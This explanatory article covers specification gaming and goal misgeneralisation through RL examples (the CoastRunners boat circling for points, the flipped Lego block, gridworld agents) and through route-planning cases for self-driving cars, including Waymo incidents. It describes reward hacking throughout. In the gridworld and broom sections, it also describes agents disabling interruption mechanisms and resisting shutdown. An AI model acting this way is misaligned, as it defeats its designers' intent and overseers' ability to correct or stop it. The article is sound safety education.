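# Specification gaming: why a self-driving car or a learned system can be able to do what its designers want and still aim at something else

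## What is specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that scores well on a task as the designers wrote it down but does not achieve what they wanted. The usual definition, from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI laboratory DeepMind, is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". People do this too, as when a student copies a classmate's homework and gets the mark without learning what the homework was meant to teach.

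The *specification* is whatever the designers score the system on, such as a reward function, a cost function, a suite of software tests or a written instruction. The *intended outcome* is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The two can differ by very little. Krakovna and colleagues retell a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face off the floor. The reward did not require the block to be the right way up or near the blue one.

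DeepMind's researchers count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the scoring formula, because designers make assumptions there that can also turn out false. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics happened to allow.

Many authors use "reward hacking" to mean specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a score. For current language models, they count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it.

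### Reward, return and policy

Most of the classic examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. After each step a *reward function* produces a number, the reward, and the *return* is the total of these rewards over a whole run, or episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is a number just below one, such as 0.99.

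Training usually starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent runs through an episode, the reward function scores it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a higher return more likely. The agent also keeps trying some actions that look worse, since one of them may lead to a higher return. Over thousands or millions of steps, the return tends to climb. The reward is the only information the algorithm gets about how good an action is. If two ways of behaving produce different returns, training favours the one with the higher return, regardless of why the designers chose that reward.

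Designers often know that the reward is not quite what they want. They optimise a *proxy objective*, a measure they can use, in place of the *true objective*, the measure that would capture the intended outcome. For example, a player wins NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but a learning agent almost never achieves one, so a reward for winning alone gives it nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

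### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race around a course, and most players think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms and used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go together with finishing the race.

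The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Circling beat racing because the return is the sum of all the rewards the boat collects. The targets in the lagoon reappeared, so the boat could keep scoring from them for as long as it stayed there, and OpenAI reported that no boat could score as much by completing the course normally. Fires and collisions would have changed the result only if they had taken away more points than circling added. Once the algorithm had found this policy, the reward gave it no incentive to return to racing.

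Krakovna and colleagues later described the points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward that designers add for intermediate progress to speed up learning. OpenAI described them simply as the game's score. I think that would make the case a little more instructive, except that the same score had worked well enough for human players, who come to a racing game already expecting to race.

The layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the path, unless the items reappear. Designers therefore cannot judge a reward function without considering the environment in which it will be used.

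The learning algorithm had worked, because it found a policy with a higher return than racing. A researcher who only wanted to compare algorithms might have been pleased with it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute such behaviour to the specification. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, since a weaker one might never find the loophole and might learn something closer to the intended solution.

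### Where intention and behaviour part

A system can fail to do what its designers want without gaming its specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) helps locate the fault by distinguishing three specifications, using the example of a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants: the mug reaches its place within a certain time, and neither the mug nor anything else breaks. The design specification is the formula the designer builds in, perhaps one that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use.

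*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what the designers want and the reward formula they write, so it exists before the robot moves. The formula for delivering the mug has no term for the mug's condition, so a robot that delivers it cracked, but on time and in the right place, loses no points.

An agent can also fail to do what its designers want when its reward formula is entirely correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two such failures in a single agent, which was trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle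 and collected one penalty after another. Training had produced a policy that aimed at following the partner. This is an instance of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a different goal despite a correct reward.

The cracked mug is the only one of these failures that involves misspecification. It counts as gaming only if the robot's policy exploits the omission, so dropping the mug through clumsiness doesn't count. Krakovna's earlier list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, made the same distinction by including clear hacks and excluding solutions that were merely suboptimal.

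Specification gaming is harder to separate from goal misgeneralisation when a specification is incomplete rather than wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one, which leaves several goals consistent with the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead describes under-specification as a frequent cause of misspecified goals, and notes that both faults can occur in one system. In practice, it matters whether the unwanted behaviour earned a high score under the specification as written. If it did, better training on the same score will not remove it.

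### A score the agent never sees

Anyone who watched the boat could see that it was not racing, but the training score did not show this, because it rose just as it would have for a good racer. Researchers need a second score that is not used in training to detect the difference by measurement.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent receives rewards from a reward function *R*, while a separate performance function *R*\*, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers actually want. The paper calls it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they are identical but the agent still does badly.

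One of the grids is a miniature of the boat race. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the hidden measure is its net clockwise motion around the track. An agent that steps on and off one arrow tile enters it about 50 times in an episode of 100 steps. It earns 150 points, minus one point for each step, but makes no net progress. Circling the track earns the same amount, so the reward doesn't favor laps over stepping back and forth. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to step back and forth, earning high reward but scoring low on the hidden measure, which is characteristic of specification gaming.

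In another grid, the "lava world", the agent must reach a goal worth 50 points without stepping into lava, and the reward and the hidden measure are the same. After training, the researchers shifted the bridge across the lava by one cell. The average return fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for an entire episode, even though the reward function had no loophole that rewarded either behavior.

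To tell goal misgeneralisation from incapacity, researchers have to check whether the system still behaves competently, because the reward collapses in both cases. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system could carry out the intended task in the new situation and its behaviour fits some other goal. The size of the loss is a further clue, since an agent that did nothing or moved at random among the spheres would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the one that followed the wrong guide scored well below zero.

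The gridworlds also show that one algorithm can game a faulty reward that another does not. In one gridworld, a corridor contains a cell that halts the agent half the time, representing a human operator who needs to switch off a robot. The agent gets the highest return by taking a detour to press a button that disables this mechanism. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not, because the way it updates its estimates made it indifferent to the interruptions.

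Leike and colleagues evaluate an agent on a measure it cannot observe. They accept that this may seem unfair and breaks with the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning, but defend it because real designers will be in this position. They also note that ordinary training pushes against robustness failures, since a more robust agent collects more reward, whereas a faulty reward function provides no incentive to correct the fault.

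The method remains in use. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the proxy and the true objective, so researchers can measure exactly how far a remedy closes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that engineers log real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. A separate battery log would expose the problem, but only if the engineers had thought to keep one.

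The main limit of this approach is that someone must be able to write down the true objective, *R*\*. Experimenters can do this in a gridworld because they invented the world. Elsewhere, designers usually have only their own judgement of what they see, and surprising behaviour is not always bad. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that broke with human convention and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place this move on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

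## How can a machine be capable of the right behaviour without being set to choose it?

A route planner that can find every road to an airport can find the road its passenger would choose. It can find the other roads too, and the car takes whichever one the planner scores best. A better map or a faster search gives the planner more roads to compare but leaves the scoring as it was. Writers on AI safety draw a general argument from this, which runs roughly as follows:

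1. A capable machine can produce many behaviours, and the one its designers want is among them.
2. To act, the machine needs something that picks out one behaviour, usually by ranking the candidates.
3. The abilities that let the machine produce the behaviours do not fix the ranking.
4. The machine's complexity is therefore no evidence that it ranks behaviours as its designers would.

The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a passenger who asks an obedient, intelligent car to take them to the airport as fast as possible, and who might arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The car drives extremely well, but the trip goes wrong because the instruction mentions only speed.

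Ordinary software already separates finding the options from ranking them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described Google Maps this way in a 2012 critique, reprinted on a discussion page as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. As Karnofsky understood it, the program finds several routes, scores them on factors such as length and expected traffic, and shows the user the one with the best score. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that all intelligence involves these two steps. Where they are separate in the code, a programmer can replace the scoring rule without changing the search.

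A machine can also be skilled without having any ranking of the things it could do. *Can Current AI-Driven Cars Generate True Random Paths?* gives the example of a passenger who gives a self-driving car the command "Anywhere". The car might drive as far away as possible, circle the neighbourhood, or park and re-park in the same space until it ran out of energy, obeying the traffic rules throughout. Neither driving skill nor the law favours any of these options, so a programmer would have to add some way of choosing, even if it were only a random number generator.

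### Four roads to the airport

Suppose a planner has found four routes, and everyone involved would prefer the motorway. The table shows how many unprotected left turns each route has. These turns cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold it back, and in countries that drive on the right they are among the riskier manoeuvres in ordinary driving. The last three columns give a combined cost, explained below.

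| Route | Minutes | Kilometres | Left turns | Cost, w = 1 | Cost, w = 10 | Cost, w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 25 | 30 | 1 | 26 | 35 | 65 |
| City streets | 32 | 18 | 6 | 38 | 92 | 272 |
| Suburban detour | 55 | 48 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Hospital's ambulance road | 21 | 19 | 3 | 24 | 51 | 141 |

A planner that minimises minutes picks the ambulance road, where a private car may hold up an ambulance. One that minimises kilometres picks the city streets, and one that minimises left turns picks the detour. No planner that minimises a single measure in the table picks the motorway.

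Combining travel time and left turns in one score can make the car choose the motorway. Let the score be minutes + *w* × left turns, where *w* is the number of extra minutes the designers would accept to avoid one left turn, and let the car choose the route with the lowest score. The motorway scores 25 + *w* and the ambulance road 21 + 3*w*, so the motorway scores lower when *w* is above 2. The detour scores 55 whatever the value of *w*, so the motorway scores lower than the detour when *w* is below 30. City streets score 32 + 6*w*, which is always higher than the motorway's score because they take longer and have more left turns.

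The map gives the planner the number of left turns, the sensors and traffic data help it estimate the minutes, and the search code finds the lowest total. None of them supplies *w*, so someone has to decide how much of a passenger's time avoiding a risky turn is worth. Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has tended to focus on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that other design choices, including the cars' value functions, matter far more morally. The choice of *w* is a small example of such a design choice, and it matters because it affects every trip.

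A value of 10 selects the motorway only because the ambulance road happens to have three left turns, which has nothing to do with ambulances. If the hospital rebuilt its entrance so that the road had one left turn, the road's cost would be 21 + *w*, always four less than the motorway's. No positive value of *w* would then select the motorway, even though the planner would have passed every earlier test. To fix this, the designers would need a separate cost for using an ambulance road, and someone would have to think of ambulances first.

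The destination is a more obvious example of missing information. If a city has a million equally likely addresses, choosing one takes about 20 bits, or 20 yes-or-no answers, because 20 halvings reduce a million to about one. These bits come from the passenger, even if the car guesses the airport without asking because it found a flight booking in the passenger's calendar. Choosing one of four equally likely routes takes only two more bits, and any *w* between 2 and 30 will do, so a sensible designer's rough guess would probably work. The argument is about where the information comes from, and does not show that a lot of it is always needed.

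More data alone would improve some parts of the planner. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how these parts differ from the rest by comparing prediction with steering. Anyone can check a prediction against what happened, but the scoring rule has to reward honest forecasts. If the motorway has an 80 per cent chance of being clear, and trainers reward a forecaster in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual result, an exaggerated forecast of 100 per cent scores 0.8 on average and an honest 80 per cent scores only 0.68. If they use the logarithm of that probability, the average score for a forecast *p* is 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is highest at the honest forecast, *p* = 0.8. Good forecasters with the same data therefore tend towards the same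 answer.

Steering has no such check on its destination. According to the supplement, an instructor can teach someone to drive no matter where they hope to go. Much of the skill is therefore the same for every destination, and the destination remains a free choice. In the airport example, another year of traffic records would make the 25-minute estimate more accurate, but it would not settle whether *w* should be 10 or 40. Records of what passengers choose might, though people would then be supplying the ranking, which has its own difficulties, discussed later.

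### The end state and the path

All four routes end with the passenger at the airport, so a rule that only ranks arriving above not arriving gives them all the same score.

People often don't notice that they are relying on more than a driver's target and skill. *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will go at any junction, but can predict that they will reach the airport, because the visitor knows the friend's target and trusts their skill. The same prediction would hold for a driver who used the ambulance road. The visitor expects something better because the friend is a person, with ordinary views about comfort, danger and ambulances that nobody had to mention.

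Designers can rank the routes without meaning to. Suppose they give a learning agent a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before it, whichever route it takes. Many training methods also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 a minute, arrival after 21 minutes is worth about 0.81, arrival after 25 minutes about 0.78, and the detour about 0.58. Discounting therefore favours faster routes, and the agent earns the most by taking the ambulance road.

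A detailed enough description of the end state would also cover much of the path. A complete description of the world at the moment of arrival would show whether an ambulance had been delayed and whether the passenger was covered in vomit. The distinction between end state and path therefore depends partly on how coarsely the designers describe the ending. But some of what people care about leaves little trace, such as twenty minutes of fear in the back seat, and a designer who wrote only "at the airport" has left out even the traces that remain.

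### What happens to the variables left out

Leaving something out of a machine's score can be harmful, because the machine will often push it to an extreme rather than treat it more or less at random. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on this problem. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, Russell writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad.

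Acceleration shows how this happens. A car that starts from rest and accelerates steadily at *a* metres per second squared covers 100 metres in √(200/*a*) seconds, which is 10 seconds at *a* = 2 and 5 seconds at *a* = 8. Because the time keeps falling as *a* rises, a planner that counts only seconds chooses the hardest acceleration the car can manage. The score does not include the passenger's comfort, so the planner sacrifices it even to save a little time. If the designers add a penalty of 2.5 seconds for each metre per second squared of acceleration, the total is lowest at *a* = 2, a brisk but ordinary start. The designers have to choose the 2.5, as they do *w*.

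Russell's word "often" matters because a variable goes to an extreme only when changing it improves the score. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, describes the goal of Google Maps as arranging pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. That goal leaves out nearly everything else in the world, but this does little damage because the program has almost no way of changing anything else. A car that carries out its own plan can sacrifice comfort, its tyres and other people's safety for a better score.

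Soares's main example is Mickey Mouse in the film *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines the spell as a computer program that predicts the score of each available action and performs one that scores highly. The broom floods the place, even though the task looks modest, with credit for a full cauldron and nothing extra for each pail. Soares says this happens because the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, and because the program maximises the *expected* score, which depends on the probability that the cauldron is full.

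The second difficulty would remain even if the broom's idea of a full cauldron were exactly right. If the program puts the probability that the cauldron is full at 99.9 per cent, another pail might raise it to 99.95, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. The gain is tiny, but the score includes no penalty for fetching the pail. Mickey could subtract a little from the score for each pail, and the broom would stop once the penalty exceeded the gain. That would limit its use of pails, but a broom with other resources could use those instead. Soares thinks people who set such a task want the system not to try too hard, and this is difficult to write as a score.

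A machine that ranks outcomes also ranks being switched off, so an off switch does not avoid the problem. A broom that stops early is less likely to leave a full cauldron, so a program able to foresee this would score resisting above complying. Designers could give the broom credit for stopping when someone presses a button, but then it may score higher by influencing whether anyone presses it. They could also adjust the scores so that the button makes no difference to the expected total. Soares reports that this is equivalent to assuming nobody will ever press the button, so the system would have no reason to prevent an update that deleted the button's code. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that avoided all these faults. The faults are easier to see in a powerful imaginary broom than in a car, which an engineer can usually still switch off.

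### The orthogonality thesis

The general form of the third premise is called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom, who named it, called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" (quoted in Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*). A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so moving along one does not change your position on the other.

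The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form holds that for any goal a mind could work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special defect or complication beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

Arbital's argument for the strong form begins with an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People could work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and which plans would produce many. Both questions are factual, and a machine could answer them without being paid. People would still grow food and do scientific research, because both would help them make more paperclips. In a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* by the Machine Intelligence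 Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, he said that a system which kept working out which policy leads to the most paperclips, and then carried it out, would already be a paperclip maximiser.

An older form of the idea comes from the philosopher David Hume, who observed that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is, unless someone adds an "ought" along the way. Arbital's argument requires only the weaker claim that people can identify the factual questions and answer them separately. "It is sunny" states a fact, while "it is better to be outside" ranks two outcomes. In the airport example, the minutes and the left turns are facts, and *w* is part of the ranking.

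*General purpose intelligence* concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be unintelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. Arbital adds that some designs cannot hold some goals. For example, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl can pursue only goals defined in terms of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. These exceptions give no reason to expect a clever car to give way to ambulances, because a preference for short trips is neither self-defeating nor hard to write down.

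Soares responds to the common objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice that its goal was foolish and drop it. He says a programmer could build a machine that abandons cauldron-filling once it becomes clever enough, but could equally build one that never does. Armstrong's paper repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get at chess before it started feeding the hungry. Arbital explains why reflection alone need not help, using the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He would refuse it because he judges its effects by his current values. Similarly, if a planner could rewrite its own cost function and scored the rewrite by expected minutes, a new rule against ambulance roads would look like a mistake.

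Human beings are an awkward case for the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky accepts that people's values change as they become smarter, and he objects a little to the word "orthogonality" for that reason. He thinks agents like this are possible, but that a paperclip maximiser is not one of them. This seems right, but it leaves open which kind of agent engineers are likely to build. Harris raised a version of this question with Yudkowsky, reporting the physicist David Deutsch's view that future AI will be like our descendants, with values continuous with our own. On Harris's account, Deutsch does not deny that a dangerous machine is possible, but he does deny that people would be careless enough to build one.

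Deutsch's view is compatible with the third premise but casts doubt on the fourth. The orthogonality thesis is only about which machines could exist. Complexity would still be some evidence of a good ranking if the complex machines that tend to exist had good rankings more often than the simple ones, and they might. A company that can build an elaborate driving system may also take more care over its cost function. Training can also produce skills and preferences together, so a car that learns how to merge from human drivers also learns something about when to merge. Ben Garfinkel discussed this sort of entanglement between goals and capabilities with Lempel, Wiblin and Keiran Harris in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020).

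The fourth step is therefore too strong. The first three premises support a weaker conclusion, that complexity does not *guarantee* a good ranking and that anyone who wants to know how a machine ranks its options has to look at where the ranking came from. If complex machines do rank things well, it will be because of how people built or trained them. The weaker conclusion is still enough to refute the assumption that a machine clever enough to find the right route will take it.

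### Machines with no explicit objective

An airport shuttle that follows a fixed list of turns takes the motorway every day. It has no cost function and doesn't compare routes. Many useful machines work like this, which seems to count against the second premise.

Rohin Shah, who later led the study of the agent that followed the wrong guide past the coloured spheres, argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that an intelligent system, too, can select actions without searching through them and rating their consequences by an explicit function. According to several theorems in decision theory, an agent with preferences can be exploited unless it uses probabilities and maximises expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how much it prefers each outcome. These theorems apply only to agents that have preferences, and Shah argues that they don't require an intelligent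 machine to have any. He still expects advanced systems to pursue goals by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient, but he would like researchers to look for alternatives.

The second premise holds for the shuttle if it requires only that something selects the behaviour, but not if it requires the machine itself to contain a ranking. Somebody in an office compared the roads and wrote down the best one before the shuttle left the depot. On an ordinary day this works better than a planner with a poor cost function. When the motorway closes, though, the shuttle's instructions include no alternative, and it has no way to choose one.

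In Karnofsky's objection, a person makes the final choice. Google Maps displays a route and the user decides whether to follow it, so a passenger who sees the ambulance road on the screen can ask for another route. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, whereas an agent carries out the best-scoring action itself. Having a person check the plan is a good defence when the plan is short enough to read, but it is less useful in a moving car, which has to choose its speed and position many times a second.

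The shuttle does maximise agreement with its list, as a defender of the argument might reply to Shah. But anything can be described as maximising something. If we give a score of 1 to whatever a machine actually did and 0 to every alternative, the machine has maximised that score perfectly. *General purpose intelligence* states the general result that any agent making a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function. In the discussion below Shah's essay, Adrià Garriga-Alonso extends this to rocks and screwdrivers, saying that a rock "optimises" for keeping its molecules together. Because this kind of description fits a rock as well as a car, it does not help anyone predict what either will do next.

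The argument has content only if the ranking affects what the machine does. This is easy to check with a route planner. Changing *w* from 10 to 1 makes the car switch from the motorway to the ambulance road, while its map and travel-time estimates stay the same, so the ranking is separate from them and controls the choice.

Learned systems are harder to examine in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that, roughly, anything pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by beliefs and a utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the theorem doesn't imply that real AI systems have separate modules for prediction and steering. Good prediction itself takes some steering. A scientist, for example, has to plan experiments and decide what to think about next. In a neural network that turns camera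 images directly into steering commands, engineers may find no number corresponding to *w*. They can still compare what the car does in many new situations and ask which simple goal best predicts its choices. This is weaker evidence of the car's goal than reading a cost function would give, and it depends on testing the right situations.

### Simple goals and complicated behaviour

A machine that follows a simple rule can behave in such complicated ways that it seems to have weighed many considerations. A car that crosses a city by side streets, avoids a closed bridge and rejoins the main road at the right moment is good at finding routes, but it may be choosing them only to minimise travel time.

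A route-planning rule can be much simpler than the routes it produces, because most of a route's complexity comes from the city. A trip with 40 junctions, and three ways to go at each, has 3⁴⁰ possible sequences of turns, or about 12 billion billion, so specifying one of them would take about 63 bits. The designers don't have to supply any of those bits to a planner that already has the map, the traffic data, the destination and the rule, because it can calculate the whole sequence.

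The same holds for more ambitious goals. Making as many paperclips as possible is a simple aim, but an agent pursuing it well would need mines, factories and a lot of science. Arbital argues that the agent could do the research without loving science for its own sake, as long as it could work out that research leads to more paperclips. Someone who saw only its laboratories might mistakenly think it was curious.

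*Complexity of value* is a different idea, that what people want cannot be reduced to a short rule. A passenger who wants to get to the airport also cares about time, risk, comfort, expense and other people's emergencies, and most passengers could add to the list if something new went wrong. If human values are this complex, a simple objective will usually leave some of them out. The outcome may be intricate and still lack something people cared about. Complicated behaviour is therefore poor evidence about the goal behind it, in clever and simple machines alike.

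### A bad route from a good objective

A machine can also behave badly when its goal is good. The objective of Alex Flint's unreliable autonomous car is to arrive as early as possible, which its passenger would accept. But the car takes the slow route and arrives at 2 pm, although the fast route would get it there at 1 pm.

The fault is in how the car chooses a route. Its program lists sentences that give an arrival time for each route, such as "if the car takes the slow route it arrives at 2 pm, and if it takes the fast route it arrives at 3 pm". It goes through the list in random order and tries to prove each sentence from a model of the roads and of its own program. As soon as it proves one, it stops and takes the route with the earliest arrival time in that sentence.

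Suppose the sentence above comes up first. It looks false, because the fast route really gets the car there by 1 pm. But the car's model of itself implies that if the sentence has a proof, the program will find it and choose the slow route. The car will then arrive at 2 pm, so the first half of the sentence is true. The second half is also true, because the car will not take the fast route, and in formal logic an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The car can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true.

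Under Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, the program finds it, and the car takes the slow route. Flint limits the search to proofs of up to a million characters, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Flint thought the technical argument was about 85 per cent likely to be correct.

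This car already ranks 1 pm above 2 pm, so improving the objective would not help. Its designers would have to change how it works out what would happen on a road it does not take. Ordinary route planners avoid this problem by calculating each route's time separately and comparing the times. Someone who saw only the slow trip could easily blame the cost function and might spend a long time adjusting *w*.

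## Do the strange routes of real self-driving cars show this gap?

Real self-driving cars do take strange routes. In at least one well-documented case, involving school buses, the cause was the way the car ranked its options. The more famous cases, in which cars drove in circles, have no published explanation, and an ordinary software fault would explain them as well as a bad objective would. Nearly all the public incidents described here involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

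### How a self-driving car chooses what to do

*Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke et al., 2021) describes how the traditional design splits driving into stages. A routing program first picks a sequence of roads on a map. As the car drives, its sensors collect data and the car works out where it is on the map. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, such as a van or a cyclist, and prediction software estimates what each will do next. A behaviour planner decides how the car should respond, for example by waiting or overtaking. A motion planner then works out an exact path for the next few seconds, and control software turns the path into steering and braking.

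Planners commonly generate many candidate movements, score each one and carry out the best. The weights in that score express some of the designers' preferences. Like *w* in the airport example, they set how much delay the designers will accept in return for, say, a wider gap to a cyclist. Hard rules instead remove candidates altogether. If a rule forbids crossing a red light, the planner rejects any movement that crosses one, however much time it would save.

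Riders also supply some preferences. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, when Waymo opened its freeway service to paying customers, it offered freeway trips to those who had selected that option in the app, provided the freeway would be substantially faster. Someone had to decide how much faster counts as "substantially". Preferences also come from training data, since a network that learned from drivers who leave small gaps will tend to propose small gaps.

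Hawke and colleagues at the London company Wayve wanted to replace most of these stages with a single neural network trained on driving data, a design known as end to end. They thought perception was already good enough for most purposes, and that hand-built planning was holding the older design back because it copes badly with situations its designers did not foresee. In their design, the network learns which movement to make, given a goal such as a route. Conventional control software can still follow the chosen path, and separate hand-written checks can guard against particular dangers. Designers have no cost weights to set, so they express their preferences by choosing training examples, or through a reward for good driving, which Hawke and colleagues described in 2021 as largely unexplored.

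Companies disclose little about how their current systems divide the work. In its recall reports from 2025 and 2026, Waymo does not give cost weights or specify how much of its software is learned. It does describe changing how its software predicts other road users and prioritizes one hazard over another. Its engineers could therefore still trace some faults to a particular part of the system, which would be harder if one large network ran the car.

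### The circling cars

In December 2024 a passer-by filmed an empty Waymo circling a roundabout. Hill, in *Waymo robotaxi gets stuck endlessly circling roundabout*, mentions "some reports" of 37 loops. Waymo confirmed that nobody was on board and said it had already addressed the problem with a software update. Hill credits the company's engineers with rescuing the car, but according to Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times*, it is unclear how the loop ended. Waymo's remote staff cannot drive the cars themselves, but they can set a new waypoint for a car to drive to.

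On 9 December 2024, Mike Johns, an AI consultant, was taking a Waymo from Scottsdale, Arizona, to the airport when it began to circle a car park. A support agent told him that the car might have a "routing issue". *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) reports that Johns counted eight circles and that the agent said she could not control the car but was trying to get it to pull over. Waymo said the delay was just over five minutes and that a later software update fixed the fault, according to Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*.

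Waymo did not publish a cause in either case. We can't infer one from the software updates, because an update can correct a weight in the planner's objective, a map, a rule or a plain programming error.

Both cars look a little like the boat that circled a lagoon for points, but the boat earned something on every lap. A car that minimises travel time gains nothing from a second trip round a roundabout, though it might still make one if it did not plan far enough ahead. Suppose leaving the roundabout means squeezing across a lane of traffic, which carries a penalty of 12, while another lap carries a penalty of 10. A planner that looks only one lap ahead chooses the lap, and does the same each time it reaches the exit. A planner that counted the whole journey would include the 12 for leaving in both options, so it would compare 12 for leaving now with 22 for leaving after one more lap. The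 weights on traffic and time could both be sensible here, and the one-lap planner's score would still be wrong because it leaves out the rest of the trip. This is only one possible explanation, since a map that wrongly showed the exit as closed could produce the same video.

Other odd routes are no better explained:

- In August 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, took a wrong route and its passengers got out in the street. The incident monitor's entry, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica*, is a short AI-generated summary with no cause and no statement from the company.
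- A tourist in San Francisco found himself in a multi-storey car park full of robotaxis halfway through his ride. He told the station behind ABC7 News' *Waymo detour leaves SF tourist temporarily stuck inside garage with other robotaxis* that the Waymo representative who got him out could not work out why the car had gone there.
- In May 2026 empty Waymos kept driving into a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, turning round and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven one morning.

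The Atlanta case is the one that an objective could most easily explain. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports Waymo's statement that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand. A program that positioned cars by expected pick-up time, with no penalty for annoying residents, might well send them all down the same quiet street. Waymo said that it had addressed "this routing behavior" but did not disclose the cause, so a map error is just as possible.

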